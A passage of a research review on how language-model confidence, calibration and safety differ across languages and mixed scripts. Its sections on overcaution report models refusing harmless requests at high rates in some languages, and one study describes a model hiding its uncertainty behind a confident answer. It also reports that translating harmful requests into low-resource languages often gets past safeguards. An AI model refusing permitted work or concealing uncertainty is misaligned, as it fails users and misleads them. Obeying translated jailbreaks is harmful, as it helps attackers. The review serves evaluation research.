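Recalibrating the model in each language can help an operator set the confidence threshold, but it can't raise the share of questions that are safe to answer. Grimbly tried Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts a model's raw confidence into a more accurate value. It cut the average ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left coverage at 7.5 percent on the test half of the data. Because the curve always rises, the answers stay in the same order of confidence, with the same errors among the most confident ones.

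### Weaker confidence or harder questions?

The same question can be harder for a model in Wolof than in English, and even in English, confidence does a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones on hard questions. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The gap of 0.216 between English and the African languages could therefore arise because confidence is a less reliable guide to correctness in those languages, or because the questions are harder for the model in them.

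Grimbly tried to separate these explanations by scoring each English question's difficulty as the share of 5,226 other models that had got it wrong. He then selected English questions, starting with the hardest, until English accuracy rose to the African level. The African languages no longer had a lower AUROC than English on these questions. Their AUROC was 0.015 higher, and the interval for the difference included zero.

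He also compared the languages on questions that were equally hard in English. He sorted the questions into ten groups from easiest to hardest, calculated AUROC for both sides within each group, and averaged the results. The gap was 0.191, almost as large as before. With other weightings and a second difficulty score, between 54 and 91 percent of the original gap remained.

The two results conflict because neither comparison uses equivalent questions. Matching on accuracy compares the African languages with the English questions on which English confidence works worst, so it can hide a real weakness. Matching questions by their difficulty in English doesn't make them equally hard for the model in the African languages. In the four easiest groups, accuracy in the African languages was still 46 to 56 points lower, and the AUROC gap was generally larger where the accuracy gap was larger. Neither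 comparison can separate weaker confidence from questions that are harder in the African language.

Low accuracy alone does not produce the gap. When Grimbly randomly discarded correct English answers until accuracy matched, the gap stayed at about 0.22. The gap depends on which questions remain as well as on how many of the answers are right.

Coverage is 7.6 percent under either explanation, but an operator may need a better confidence signal if confidence is weak, or a model that performs better in the language if the questions are hard. Across models and languages, AUROC rose with accuracy along roughly the same curve for English and the African languages, which suggests that confidence will become more useful as accuracy improves. Size alone did not close the accuracy gap, though. From the 1.5-billion to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 55 to 82 percent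 in English but only from 30 to 39 percent in the African languages.

### Is the pattern general?

Results from other studies are more consistent for discrimination than for calibration. In Zhou and colleagues' study, all eight model families had a lower AUROC outside English, by 0.06 to 0.16. The calibration gap varied far more. Llama 3 had an ECE of 5 percent in English and 23 percent in other languages, while Olmo3 was slightly better calibrated outside English. Qwen3's ECE was similar, at 12 percent in English and 14 percent in other languages, but its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.73.

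*Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Jev, a commercial model that returns a label and a probability. In Indonesian regional languages, Jev's calibration error did not grow, but its probabilities became worse at separating wrong answers from right ones. An operator who checks only calibration could miss this problem in either model.

A model's confidence can also be too high or too low outside English, so the effect of a confidence threshold set in English is hard to predict. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open decision models, which pick from a fixed list of options and give each a probability. For each model, they chose the threshold above which 95 percent of English answers were right, then applied it to 13 other languages. Accuracy among the answers above the threshold fell to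 92.6 percent on average and to 90.0 percent in Tamil, twice the English error rate. On average, confidence fell only half as much as accuracy.

A stricter threshold can restore 95 percent accuracy, but the model then answers fewer questions. Coverage, the share it still answers, was 85 percent in English, 73 percent on average in the other languages and 60 percent in Tamil. Finding the right threshold also takes labelled examples in each language. Du and colleagues reached 93.7 percent accuracy on new items with 50 examples and 94.9 percent with 500.

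A similar problem arises when a small model passes its least confident questions to a larger one. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* with models of 1 to 4 billion parameters in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. When they ranked questions from all four languages together by confidence, the share passed on differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. On knowledge questions, low confidence was barely better than chance at identifying the errors that the larger model could correct, with an average AUROC of 0.51.

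### Commercial services

Most of these models are open and small or mid-sized, and none is a flagship such as Claude Fable 5.2, partly because many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. The closest evidence on frontier models comes from Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who tested decision services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*. They sent each service 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages, asked it to choose the user's intention from 59 options, and accepted an answer only if its probability was at least 0.9.

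| | OpenAI gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage in Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |

The threshold held back wrong answers in this test, and at most 8.2 percent of accepted answers were wrong in any language. But the services also held back many correct answers. Even among requests that a service got right in both languages, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often.

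The threshold worked less well on some tasks. When gpt-6-luna had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, up to 29 percent of the answers it accepted in a language were wrong, and the rate was highest in Urdu.

Yao and colleagues also fitted a separate threshold for each language, aiming for 5 percent errors. English coverage was still 17.3 to 18.9 points higher than the average for the other languages. This gap is much smaller than the one Grimbly found, but picking an intention from a list is easier than answering exam questions, and the two studies used different models. Neither study shows how well a frontier model's confidence would filter false statements out of a long answer.

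### Stated confidence

Users of a closed model can still ask it to state its confidence. In Grimbly's tests on AfriMMLU, stated confidence was as well calibrated as token probability in English. It was worse calibrated in the African languages, where a good signal was most needed, with an ECE of 0.56 against 0.43 for token probability. Its AUROC in those languages was 0.54, close to chance.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compares four kinds of confidence score on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. All four were best calibrated in English. Token probabilities were the best calibrated of the four scores, and stated percentages were the worst.

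Native speakers also assigned probabilities to phrases that express doubt or certainty. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain phrases higher probabilities than speakers of most of the other languages did. Such phrases may therefore deter fewer readers from trusting an answer in Italian and Hindi, although only 7 to 10 people per language gave usable ratings.

Models sometimes don't tell the user that they are unsure. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was unsure of the wording of a Swahili question and considered several readings in its written reasoning. It then gave a confident answer without mentioning this uncertainty.

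A model's confidence also depends on the language used to ask about it. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had ten open models judge whether their own answers were true, and varied the languages of the question, the answer and the judgement request. Changing only the language of the judgement request shifted average ECE by up to 0.04. In an extreme case, a correct French answer got a confidence of 1.00 when the request was in English or French, and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. Asking for the answer in the same language as the question or the judgement request raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 on two of the three tests, but did not improve calibration.

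### Does working in English help?

One possible remedy is to translate the question into English or have the model reason in English. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that models are generally more accurate when they reason in English, but that they sometimes make translation errors they would probably have avoided by reasoning in the original language. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) proposes adding a translation only when a detector finds that the model has misunderstood the question. This helped most in low-resource languages.

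The advantage of English may also depend on training. In *ReasonXL* (2026), two small models trained to reason in German or Italian matched or beat their original performance in English. But these studies measured accuracy, and higher accuracy doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are easier to catch.

When Grimbly machine-translated the African-language questions into English, accuracy rose by 9 points. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose by 0.06. Among questions of equal difficulty in English, translation closed about a quarter of the AUROC gap.

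Translation helped more in Yao and colleagues' test. At the fixed threshold of 0.9, translation cut the English advantage on requests answered correctly in both languages from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points. The gap in coverage shrank less with a separate threshold for each language and a 5 percent error target.

| English lead in coverage at 5% errors | OpenAI gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
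|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 17.3 points | 18.0 points | 18.9 points |
| Translated into English | 13.7 points | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |

For gpt-6-luna, coverage in the other languages improved so little that the change could be due to chance. Translation seems to be a partial remedy, at least for short requests, but a test at one fixed threshold can make it look like a complete one.

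Giving the model a question in both its original language and English is less reliable. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, compared prompts in the original language, in English and in both. On difficult knowledge questions in Urdu and Yoruba, the bilingual prompt raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 29 to 45 percent, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 13 to 18 percent. On a reading test in the same languages, accuracy was 85 percent with English alone and 82 percent with the bilingual prompt.

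Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing from English on that reading test, but this result is hard to interpret. The test has the same questions in every language, so accuracy should be similar across language groups once everything is in English. Qwen scored 85 to 88 percent across the groups, but Llama's scores ranged from 44 to 82 percent.

Mitra and Agrawal also built a system that adds the English version of a question when the original-language prompt looks unreliable. They report higher accuracy and a lower ECE in low-resource languages. But ECE can fall without any change in the ranking of answers by confidence, so the lower ECE does not show that the system would hold back more of the remaining errors.

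## How much do unsafe-output rates differ when the same request is put in another language?

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found that harmful English requests got past GPT-4's safeguards less than 1 percent of the time, but that this rose to 79 percent when the requests were translated into low-resource languages. The rate for high-resource languages stayed below 15 percent. These figures come from summaries by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, and in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Deng and colleagues (2023) found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in response to prompts in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users were not trying to get around the safeguards.

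Later studies cover more languages and newer models, and their results vary too much to summarize with a single multiple. The largest reported gaps are in refusal rates, which can fall sharply without a matching rise in harmful help. Some recent models give harmful help more often in English than they do on average in other languages.

### Ten languages with human labels

Few tests rely on people to label the responses in every language. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that did, run jointly by government bodies, many of them AI safety institutes, from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. It appeared in January 2026, about a year after the tests.

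The tests covered two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts in five categories: 251 jailbreak attempts, which try to make a model ignore its instructions or safeguards, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. A judge model labelled every response, and human annotators in each language then checked the labels. Where an annotator disagreed with the judge model, the human label counted.

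Annotators marked a response as acceptable if it was safe and relevant. Mean acceptability was 85.1 percent for one model and 73.7 percent for the other (Vij and colleagues do not reveal which is which). Acceptability was slightly lower in most languages than in English, including well-resourced ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of English. A modest gap can mean a large rise in failures. If acceptability fell from 90 to 78 percent, the share of unacceptable responses would more than double, from 10 to 22 percent.

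The gap between languages depended heavily on the type of harm. In every language, the models were most vulnerable to jailbreak attempts, especially outside English. Against one model, 63.7 percent of these attempts succeeded in Japanese, compared with 26.3 percent in English. Against the other, 33 percent succeeded in Japanese and 23 percent in English. Annotators also found 127 cases in which the models' Korean and English responses differed in substance. The attempt succeeded only in Korean in 98 of these cases and only in English in the other 29.

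On privacy, by contrast, English acceptability was about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. The average gap between French and English was only about one point because these effects nearly cancelled out. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreak attempts.

The Canadian team translated only part of the test into Cantonese (148 prompts) and Farsi (248 prompts). None of these prompts were jailbreak attempts, so results in both languages probably look better than they would on the full set. In Farsi, 27 of 496 responses were unacceptable, and in 21 of these cases the English response to the same prompt was acceptable. The Cantonese results did not differ significantly from the English ones.

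The models also often failed to answer in the language of the prompt, and one replied in English to more than 75 percent of the Telugu prompts. Much of the Telugu output counted as harmless only because it was irrelevant to the question, so some of the responses rated acceptable in the models' weakest languages were unusable.

Vij and colleagues' results come from a single run per language, and most languages had few annotators. They attribute more than 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses, and the rest to annotators judging similar responses differently.

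### How often the judge model was wrong

The exercise also tested whether a judge model could replace the annotators. The two disagreed on more than 5 percent of labels in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Judge–human disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

These figures seem to include disagreements about whether a response was a refusal, which matter less for safety. In French, for example, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability in 97 percent of cases.

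The Japanese results show how much the judge's errors can change an unsafe-output rate. On a set of 400 prompts, annotators marked 81 of one model's responses as unacceptable (20.3 percent), while the judge marked 41 (10.3 percent). For the other model, annotators marked 30 (7.5 percent) and the judge marked 11 (2.8 percent). The judge's most common mistake across the exercise was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content.

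In Japanese, the annotators agreed with the judge every time it marked a response unacceptable, perhaps partly because they could see its labels. In Swahili, the judge missed some unsafe responses but also flagged some safe ones as unsafe. Since disagreement in English was at most 5 percent, relying on the judge would probably have hidden part of the gap between English and Japanese, but the same correction would not work for every language.

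### When refusals fall but harmful help hardly rises

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) sent 100 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, once in English and once in a Somali translation checked by a native speaker. A judge model sorted the responses into refusals, harmful help and unusable responses. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, labelled the 34 responses that the judge declined to classify. His labels matched the judge's on all 74 responses he compared.

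| Model | Language | Refused | Harmful help | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | Somali | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | English | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| | Somali | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| | Somali | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | English | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | Somali | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Refusal rates were 40 to 93 percentage points lower in Somali. Averaged over the four models, the refusal rate fell from 95 to 24 percent, but the rate of harmful help rose only from 5.3 to 7.5 percent. Harmful help increased for Gemma and Llama, stayed the same for Qwen and decreased for Aya.

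Even the 7.5 percent includes a lot of poor text. Dahir reread the 30 Somali responses that the judge had counted as harmful help and found that only nine were coherent passages written mainly in Somali. All nine came from Gemma, which gave helpful answers to 32 percent of 50 harmless Somali prompts, compared with 0 to 2 percent for the other three models. The Somali results for those three mostly reflect their weak command of the language. As models improve in a language, their harmful answers may become more usable unless their refusals improve at the same pace.

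Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama-3.1-8B in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts, but gave 35 to the 375 translated prompts (9.3 percent). Rates for individual languages ranged from 6.7 to 10.7 percent, not far from the 12 percent that Dahir found for this model in Somali. A small judge model labelled the responses, and no speakers of the languages checked them.

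Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in harmful help in *Lost in Translation?*. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B on 280 prompts in English and five Indian languages. Student reviewers corrected the machine translations, and a judge model labeled each response separately for refusal and harm. The table shows averages over the three models. The last column is 100 percent minus the first two.

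| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |

The harmful-response rate in Gujarati and Kannada was more than four times the English rate. Most of this gap comes from Llama-3-8B, whose rate exceeded 45 percent in both languages. GPT-OSS 20B rarely produced unsafe text in any language. In Hindi, the models refused slightly more often than in English, and the small rise in harmful responses could be due to chance.

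In Shukla and colleagues' results, the "neither" share was just as large in English as in Indian languages, and larger than in Hindi or Marathi. This undercuts their view that the large share in Indian languages is a sign that safety breaks down outside English. They also compare their results with much higher refusal rates in French, German and Spanish, but those rates come from another study with a different set-up, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of language.

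Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, also refused far fewer harmful requests in four West African languages than in English. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, sent it 14 requests in each of the five languages. It refused about 90 percent in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers.

Faruna identified refusals by searching for English phrases, so a refusal written in Yoruba could count as compliance. These figures therefore don't show that 45 to 65 percent of responses were harmful. The paper describes four harmful responses, one in each language, but gives no total.

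Faruna wrote blunt requests in English but gave many of those in other languages a local cultural or historical setting. The fall in refusals could therefore come from the wording as well as the language.

With 14 prompts, the order of the four languages is also uncertain. The Igala result, roughly five refusals out of 14, is compatible with a true refusal rate of 16 to 61 percent, and the Yoruba result, roughly eight out of 14, with a rate of 33 to 79 percent.

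### Sixty languages and eight models

The broadest test, reported in *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), directly measured how often eight open models gave harmful help. It used 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with many versions of each generated in 60 languages, for nearly 3,000 prompts per language. A judge model labelled the responses, and two judges from a different model family confirmed the direction of the main results on a sample of 5,000.

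The table shows harmful-response rates in English, the average for translated prompts, and two languages with very different rates.

| Model | English | Translated | Lower example | Higher example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2% | 13.7% | French, 2.4% | Albanian, 25.8% |
| Apertus-70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | French, 3.7% | Hungarian, 24.0% |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8% | 10.1% | French, 4.9% | Armenian, 17.7% |
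| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.3% | 1.9% | German, 0.1% | Yoruba, 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.4% | French, 0.1% | Zulu, 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2% | 0.4% | Dutch, 0.0% | Zulu, 3.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.0% | 4.2% | Japanese, 1.9% | Basque, 10.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0% | 5.3% | Dutch, 0.4% | Yoruba, 16.0% |

Olmo looks almost perfectly safe in English but gives harmful help with about one in seven translated prompts. Qwen and GPT-OSS have very low unsafe-output rates in nearly every language. Gemma and Llama produce unsafe output more often in English than in the average translation.

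These averages hide large differences. Llama's rate in Yoruba is twice its English rate, and its rate in Japanese, a high-resource language, is 14.5 percent, almost as high as in Yoruba.

A language's resource level does not reliably predict its unsafe-output rate. Olmo gave harmful help on 24.4 percent of prompts in Greek and 21.9 percent in Hungarian, compared with 15.2 percent in Zulu and 7.8 percent in Amharic. This may be because Olmo can generate Greek, but not Amharic, well enough to produce a harmful answer. That would fit the Somali results, where most failures were unusable text.

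A low rate per prompt may also offer little protection against a persistent attacker. Qwen gave harmful help on only 0.4 percent of translated prompts. But each of the 200 requests had roughly 870 versions across all languages, and for 42 percent of the requests, Qwen gave harmful help on at least one version.

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that single requests translated into four African languages mostly failed to elicit unsafe output from commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it tested only 47 prompts.

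### Refusals of harmless requests

Neuwinger and colleagues also measured over-refusal, by pairing their harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones. Seven of the eight models refused the harmless requests more often in English than on average across languages. For Apertus-70B, the over-refusal rate was 15.2 percent in English and 5.3 percent on average. Llama was the exception, at 0.7 percent in English and 7.7 percent on average.

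Comparing the two rates by language suggests that models help with harmful requests more often in some languages partly because they are less likely to refuse any request in those languages.

| Language | Llama-3.3-70B, harmful help | Llama-3.3-70B, over-refusal | Olmo-3.1-32B, harmful help | Olmo-3.1-32B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| French | 1.4% | 9.6% | 2.4% | 11.3% |
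| Dutch | 0.4% | 27.8% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| Hungarian | 1.2% | 8.6% | 21.9% | 0.5% |
| Japanese | 14.5% | 0.7% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Bengali | 14.0% | 1.2% | 25.1% | 1.5% |
| Yoruba | 16.0% | 0.3% | 16.8% | 1.7% |

Llama almost never gives harmful help in Dutch, but it refuses more than a quarter of harmless Dutch requests. In Japanese it rarely refuses harmless requests but helps with one harmful request in seven. Llama may therefore be no better at telling harmful from harmless requests in Dutch than in Japanese. Olmo shows a similar tradeoff, refusing most often in English and French and very rarely in Hungarian.

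The over-refusal rates are probably overstated, because some of the "harmless" requests were questionable. Human reviewers of a sample in 11 languages accepted the harmless label in only 65 percent of 300 judgements. Automatic filtering also left some languages with far fewer harmless requests than others, so the languages were not all tested on the same requests.

Other studies have found no consistent direction. In *TukaBench* (2026), which covers English and several African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. Off-target output did increase in the African languages, so a low over-refusal rate in a language like Hausa or Yoruba may mean only that the model seldom produces a recognisable refusal.

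Aya refused 34 percent of Dahir's harmless Somali prompts but only 5 percent of the harmful ones. The two sets had different labellers and covered different subjects, but the higher refusal rate for harmless prompts suggests that Aya's refusals in Somali had little to do with harm.

Over-refusal of ordinary medical questions is now close to zero. *HealMed* (2026) counted outright refusals by four commercial models on 400 questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused no questions in English or German, six in Swahili (1.5 percent) and eight in Zulu (2.0 percent). The newer GPT-5.4 refused about two of the 3,600 questions across all languages (0.06 percent), and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

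Which language gets more refusals can also depend on the topic. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a finding that Chinese models refuse more questions about their country's politics when users ask in Chinese instead of English. Its own test of 22 models used requests unrelated to Chinese politics, and the refusal rate in Chinese was about the same as the average across the eight languages tested.

### What explains the spread?

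Newer models often have lower rates, but the improvement can miss the languages that need it most. Apertus-8B and its successor, Apertus-v1.5-8B, are the same size, and Neuwinger and colleagues tested both on the same prompts:

| Harmful-response rate | Apertus-8B | Apertus-v1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Average of translated prompts | 10.1% | 1.9% |
| German | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| Hausa | 10.1% | 11.1% |
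| Zulu | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| Yoruba | 9.6% | 15.5% |

The newer model is much safer in English and German, but slightly less safe in Hausa and Zulu and clearly less safe in Yoruba. The unsafe-output rate in Yoruba was 1.4 times the English rate for the older model and is about 50 times the English rate for the newer one. Part of the improvement may come from extra caution, since the average over-refusal rate rose from 10.2 to 25.1 percent.

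Comparisons between studies are a weaker guide to progress over time. Gaikwad suggests that the drop from 79 percent in 2023 to 9.3 percent in his test fits with better multilingual safety training. But the first figure is for GPT-4 and the second is for a small Llama model, and the two studies used different prompts and labelled responses differently.

A larger model is not always safer. Apertus-70B gave harmful help with 13.0 percent of translated prompts and Apertus-8B with 10.1 percent, although the larger model has almost nine times as many parameters. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that a model's safety training matters more than its size. Size may still matter indirectly, because a small model is more likely to produce unusable text in a language like Somali, so refusal gaps measured on small models may not apply to large ones.

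Which harmful requests are tested can change both the size and the direction of the gap between languages. In Gaikwad's five translated languages, Llama gave unsafe responses to 4.4 percent of ordinary harmful requests but 19.2 percent of those with extra background text. Gaikwad left out copyright prompts because the model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent ones in Yoruba. Including them would have raised the English rate for reasons that have little to do with safeguards.

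Whether Gemma-4-31B gave harmful responses more often in English or in translation depended on the set of prompts. On the original HarmBench requests, its harmful-response rate was 6.5 percent in English and 4.2 percent in translation. On a second set of 500 requests in 44 languages, the rate was 0.8 percent in English and 3.2 percent in translation.

Small samples also make the differences uncertain. Gaikwad's zero unsafe responses to 75 English prompts are compatible with a true rate of almost 5 percent, so the real gap could be much smaller than the measured 9.3 percentage points. His 375 translated prompts are the same 75 requests in five languages, so they provide less information than 375 different requests would.

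A study with separate random samples needs about 430 requests per language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe-output rate from 5 percent in one language to 10 percent in another. Dahir had 100 requests, Gaikwad 75 and Faruna 14. Neuwinger and colleagues had thousands of prompts per language, but these were versions of only 200 requests.

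## What happens when a prompt mixes languages or scripts?

Most of the tests described so far use prompts written in one language and its usual script, but many people don't write that way. A Hindi speaker may use English nouns in a Hindi sentence, a Kenyan may switch between Swahili and English, and an Arabic speaker may type Arabic in Latin letters. Safety researchers often study such prompts as a way around safeguards, but many users write this way routinely, so any estimate of everyday failure rates should include these prompts too.

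### How common are mixed prompts?

*Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) states that most people are multilingual and that most multilinguals code-switch. There is less evidence on how often they do so with a chatbot. Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, had 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba hold two short chatbot conversations. Many people there use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole, Papiamentu/o. The students switched languages between messages but rarely within one. Their language choice also varied by topic, with Papiamentu/o and Spanish making up 15 percent of messages about university life and 24 percent of those about local food and culture.

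People messaging in Hindi or Telugu may write mostly in Latin letters. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) sampled 3,153 WhatsApp messages to a maternal health organisation in India. They found Latin letters in 702 of the 860 Hindi messages and 383 of the 523 Telugu messages, but only 165 of the 418 Marathi messages. A test in the usual Hindi script would represent less than a fifth of the Hindi messages in this sample. According to *The Invisible Gap* (2026), three well-known multilingual question-answering tests contain no romanised text.

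### Four ways to change a prompt

The table shows four versions of a harmless request, "Write a poem about rain".

| Change | Example | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Full translation | बारिश पर एक कविता लिखो | Hindi words, grammar and script |
| Code-switching | बारिश पर एक poem लिखो | A Hindi sentence with an English word |
| Transliteration | baarish par ek kavita likho | Hindi words and grammar in Latin letters |
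| Partial translation | Write a poem about बारिश | An English instruction with a Hindi subject |

Partial translation is a controlled form of code-switching. The researcher chooses which part of the request changes language, and can then test whether the language of the instruction or the language of its subject has more effect. Real messages often combine several changes. For example, "baarish par ek poem likho" ("write a poem about rain") puts an English word in a Hindi sentence and spells the Hindi in Latin letters. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* that speakers of Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Urdu often use Latin letters when they mix in English, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers usually keep their own script.

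Transliterating a word changes how a model splits it into tokens. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the model's tokeniser needs 1.84 times as many tokens for romanised text as for the usual script, averaged over eight Indian languages. For Tamil, the count rises from 2.3 to 6.0 tokens per word. Other tokenisers may show a different ratio, since the developers designed this one with Indian languages in mind.

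Most mixed-language test prompts are artificial. *BanglaShield* (2026), for example, makes them by replacing words in Bangla prompts, and warns that this does not reproduce the grammar of natural code-switching. In Winata and colleagues' study, native speakers preferred mixed sentences that kept the grammar of the non-English language, but models scored slightly higher on sentences with English grammar. Artificial mixes may therefore be a little easier for models than real ones.

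### Are answers to mixed questions less accurate?

Few studies measure factual errors on questions that mix languages, and fewer compare the results with those for each language alone. *Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for reading, exam and inference questions. The researchers used a language model to swap nouns between parallel versions of each question. The table shows the share of correct answers for English and Arabic.

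| Model | English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic with English nouns | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 66% | 66% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69% | 65% | 66% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61% | 52% | 52% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 48% | 44% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% | 48% | 35% |

Accuracy on mixed-language prompts usually falls between the model's accuracy in each language alone, but it can fall below both when the model is strong in both. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 69 percent in English and 68 percent in French, but 65 percent in English with French nouns. Mixing itself seems to lower accuracy slightly, which is hard to see when the model is much weaker in one of the languages.

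Telling a model to expect mixed text does not reliably improve its accuracy. The instruction raised Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy on English-based mixes to between 70 and 72 percent, but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's to between 50 and 64 percent.

Winata and colleagues tested models on short factual questions that they had to answer from memory. Averaged over 11 models, scores were about 11 percent lower on mixed-language questions than on the English originals. GPT-4.1's score fell from 40.1 to 36.8 out of 100. They didn't test the questions in the other language alone, so the study can't show whether scores on mixed questions fall between those for the two languages.

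Winata and colleagues tested four Indian languages in both their usual script and Latin letters, and neither script was consistently easier across all the models. But the script could make a large difference for an individual model. On mixed Marathi–English questions, GPT-OSS 20B scored 19.2 points in the usual script and 11.7 in Latin letters, while GPT-4.1 scored 35.7 and 35.1.

In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) measured hallucination directly by asking three small models questions about a passage in English, Hindi and "Hinglish". The Hinglish versions were Hindi text with some content words replaced by English ones.

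| Model | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6% | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5% | 96.7% | 94.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1% | over 99% | over 99% |

The Hindi and Hinglish rates are probably much too high. Singh counted an answer as a hallucination if it shared too few words with a single reference answer, so a correct answer could fail if it was worded differently or was in English when the question was in Hindi. The English set was about half the size of the Hindi one, so many Hindi questions had no English counterpart. Hindi and Hinglish are easier to compare because they use the same questions, but two of the models had so few passing answers in either that a difference would be hard to detect.

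### Romanised text in health messages

Khullar and colleagues asked models to sort health messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to judge. Most models did about as well in the usual scripts as in English, or slightly better. Every model did worst on romanised messages, even though these use the same alphabet as English and the same words as messages in the usual scripts.

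People who type in Latin letters may also ask different questions, so Khullar and colleagues ran a second test on 453 prompts that physicians had already labelled. They had GPT-4o translate each prompt into both scripts. Scores averaged over five models were still 5.4 points lower for romanised text.

Converting the romanised messages back to their usual script removed the gap for GPT-4o and nearly all of it for Qwen3-Next-80B. The figures below are F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) out of 100 on the real messages.

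| Input | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages written in the usual script | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanised messages | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanised, converted to the usual script | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Romanised, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |

One kind of error became less common in romanised text, even though the score was lower. On average, the four best models labelled 15.3 percent of romanised emergencies as non-emergencies, compared with 21.2 percent in the usual script. But they were more likely to decide that a romanised message had too little information. They did this for 25.2 percent of romanised non-emergencies, compared with 12.8 percent in the usual script. For this service, romanised text mainly led to more unnecessary requests for clarification.

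### Answers in the wrong language

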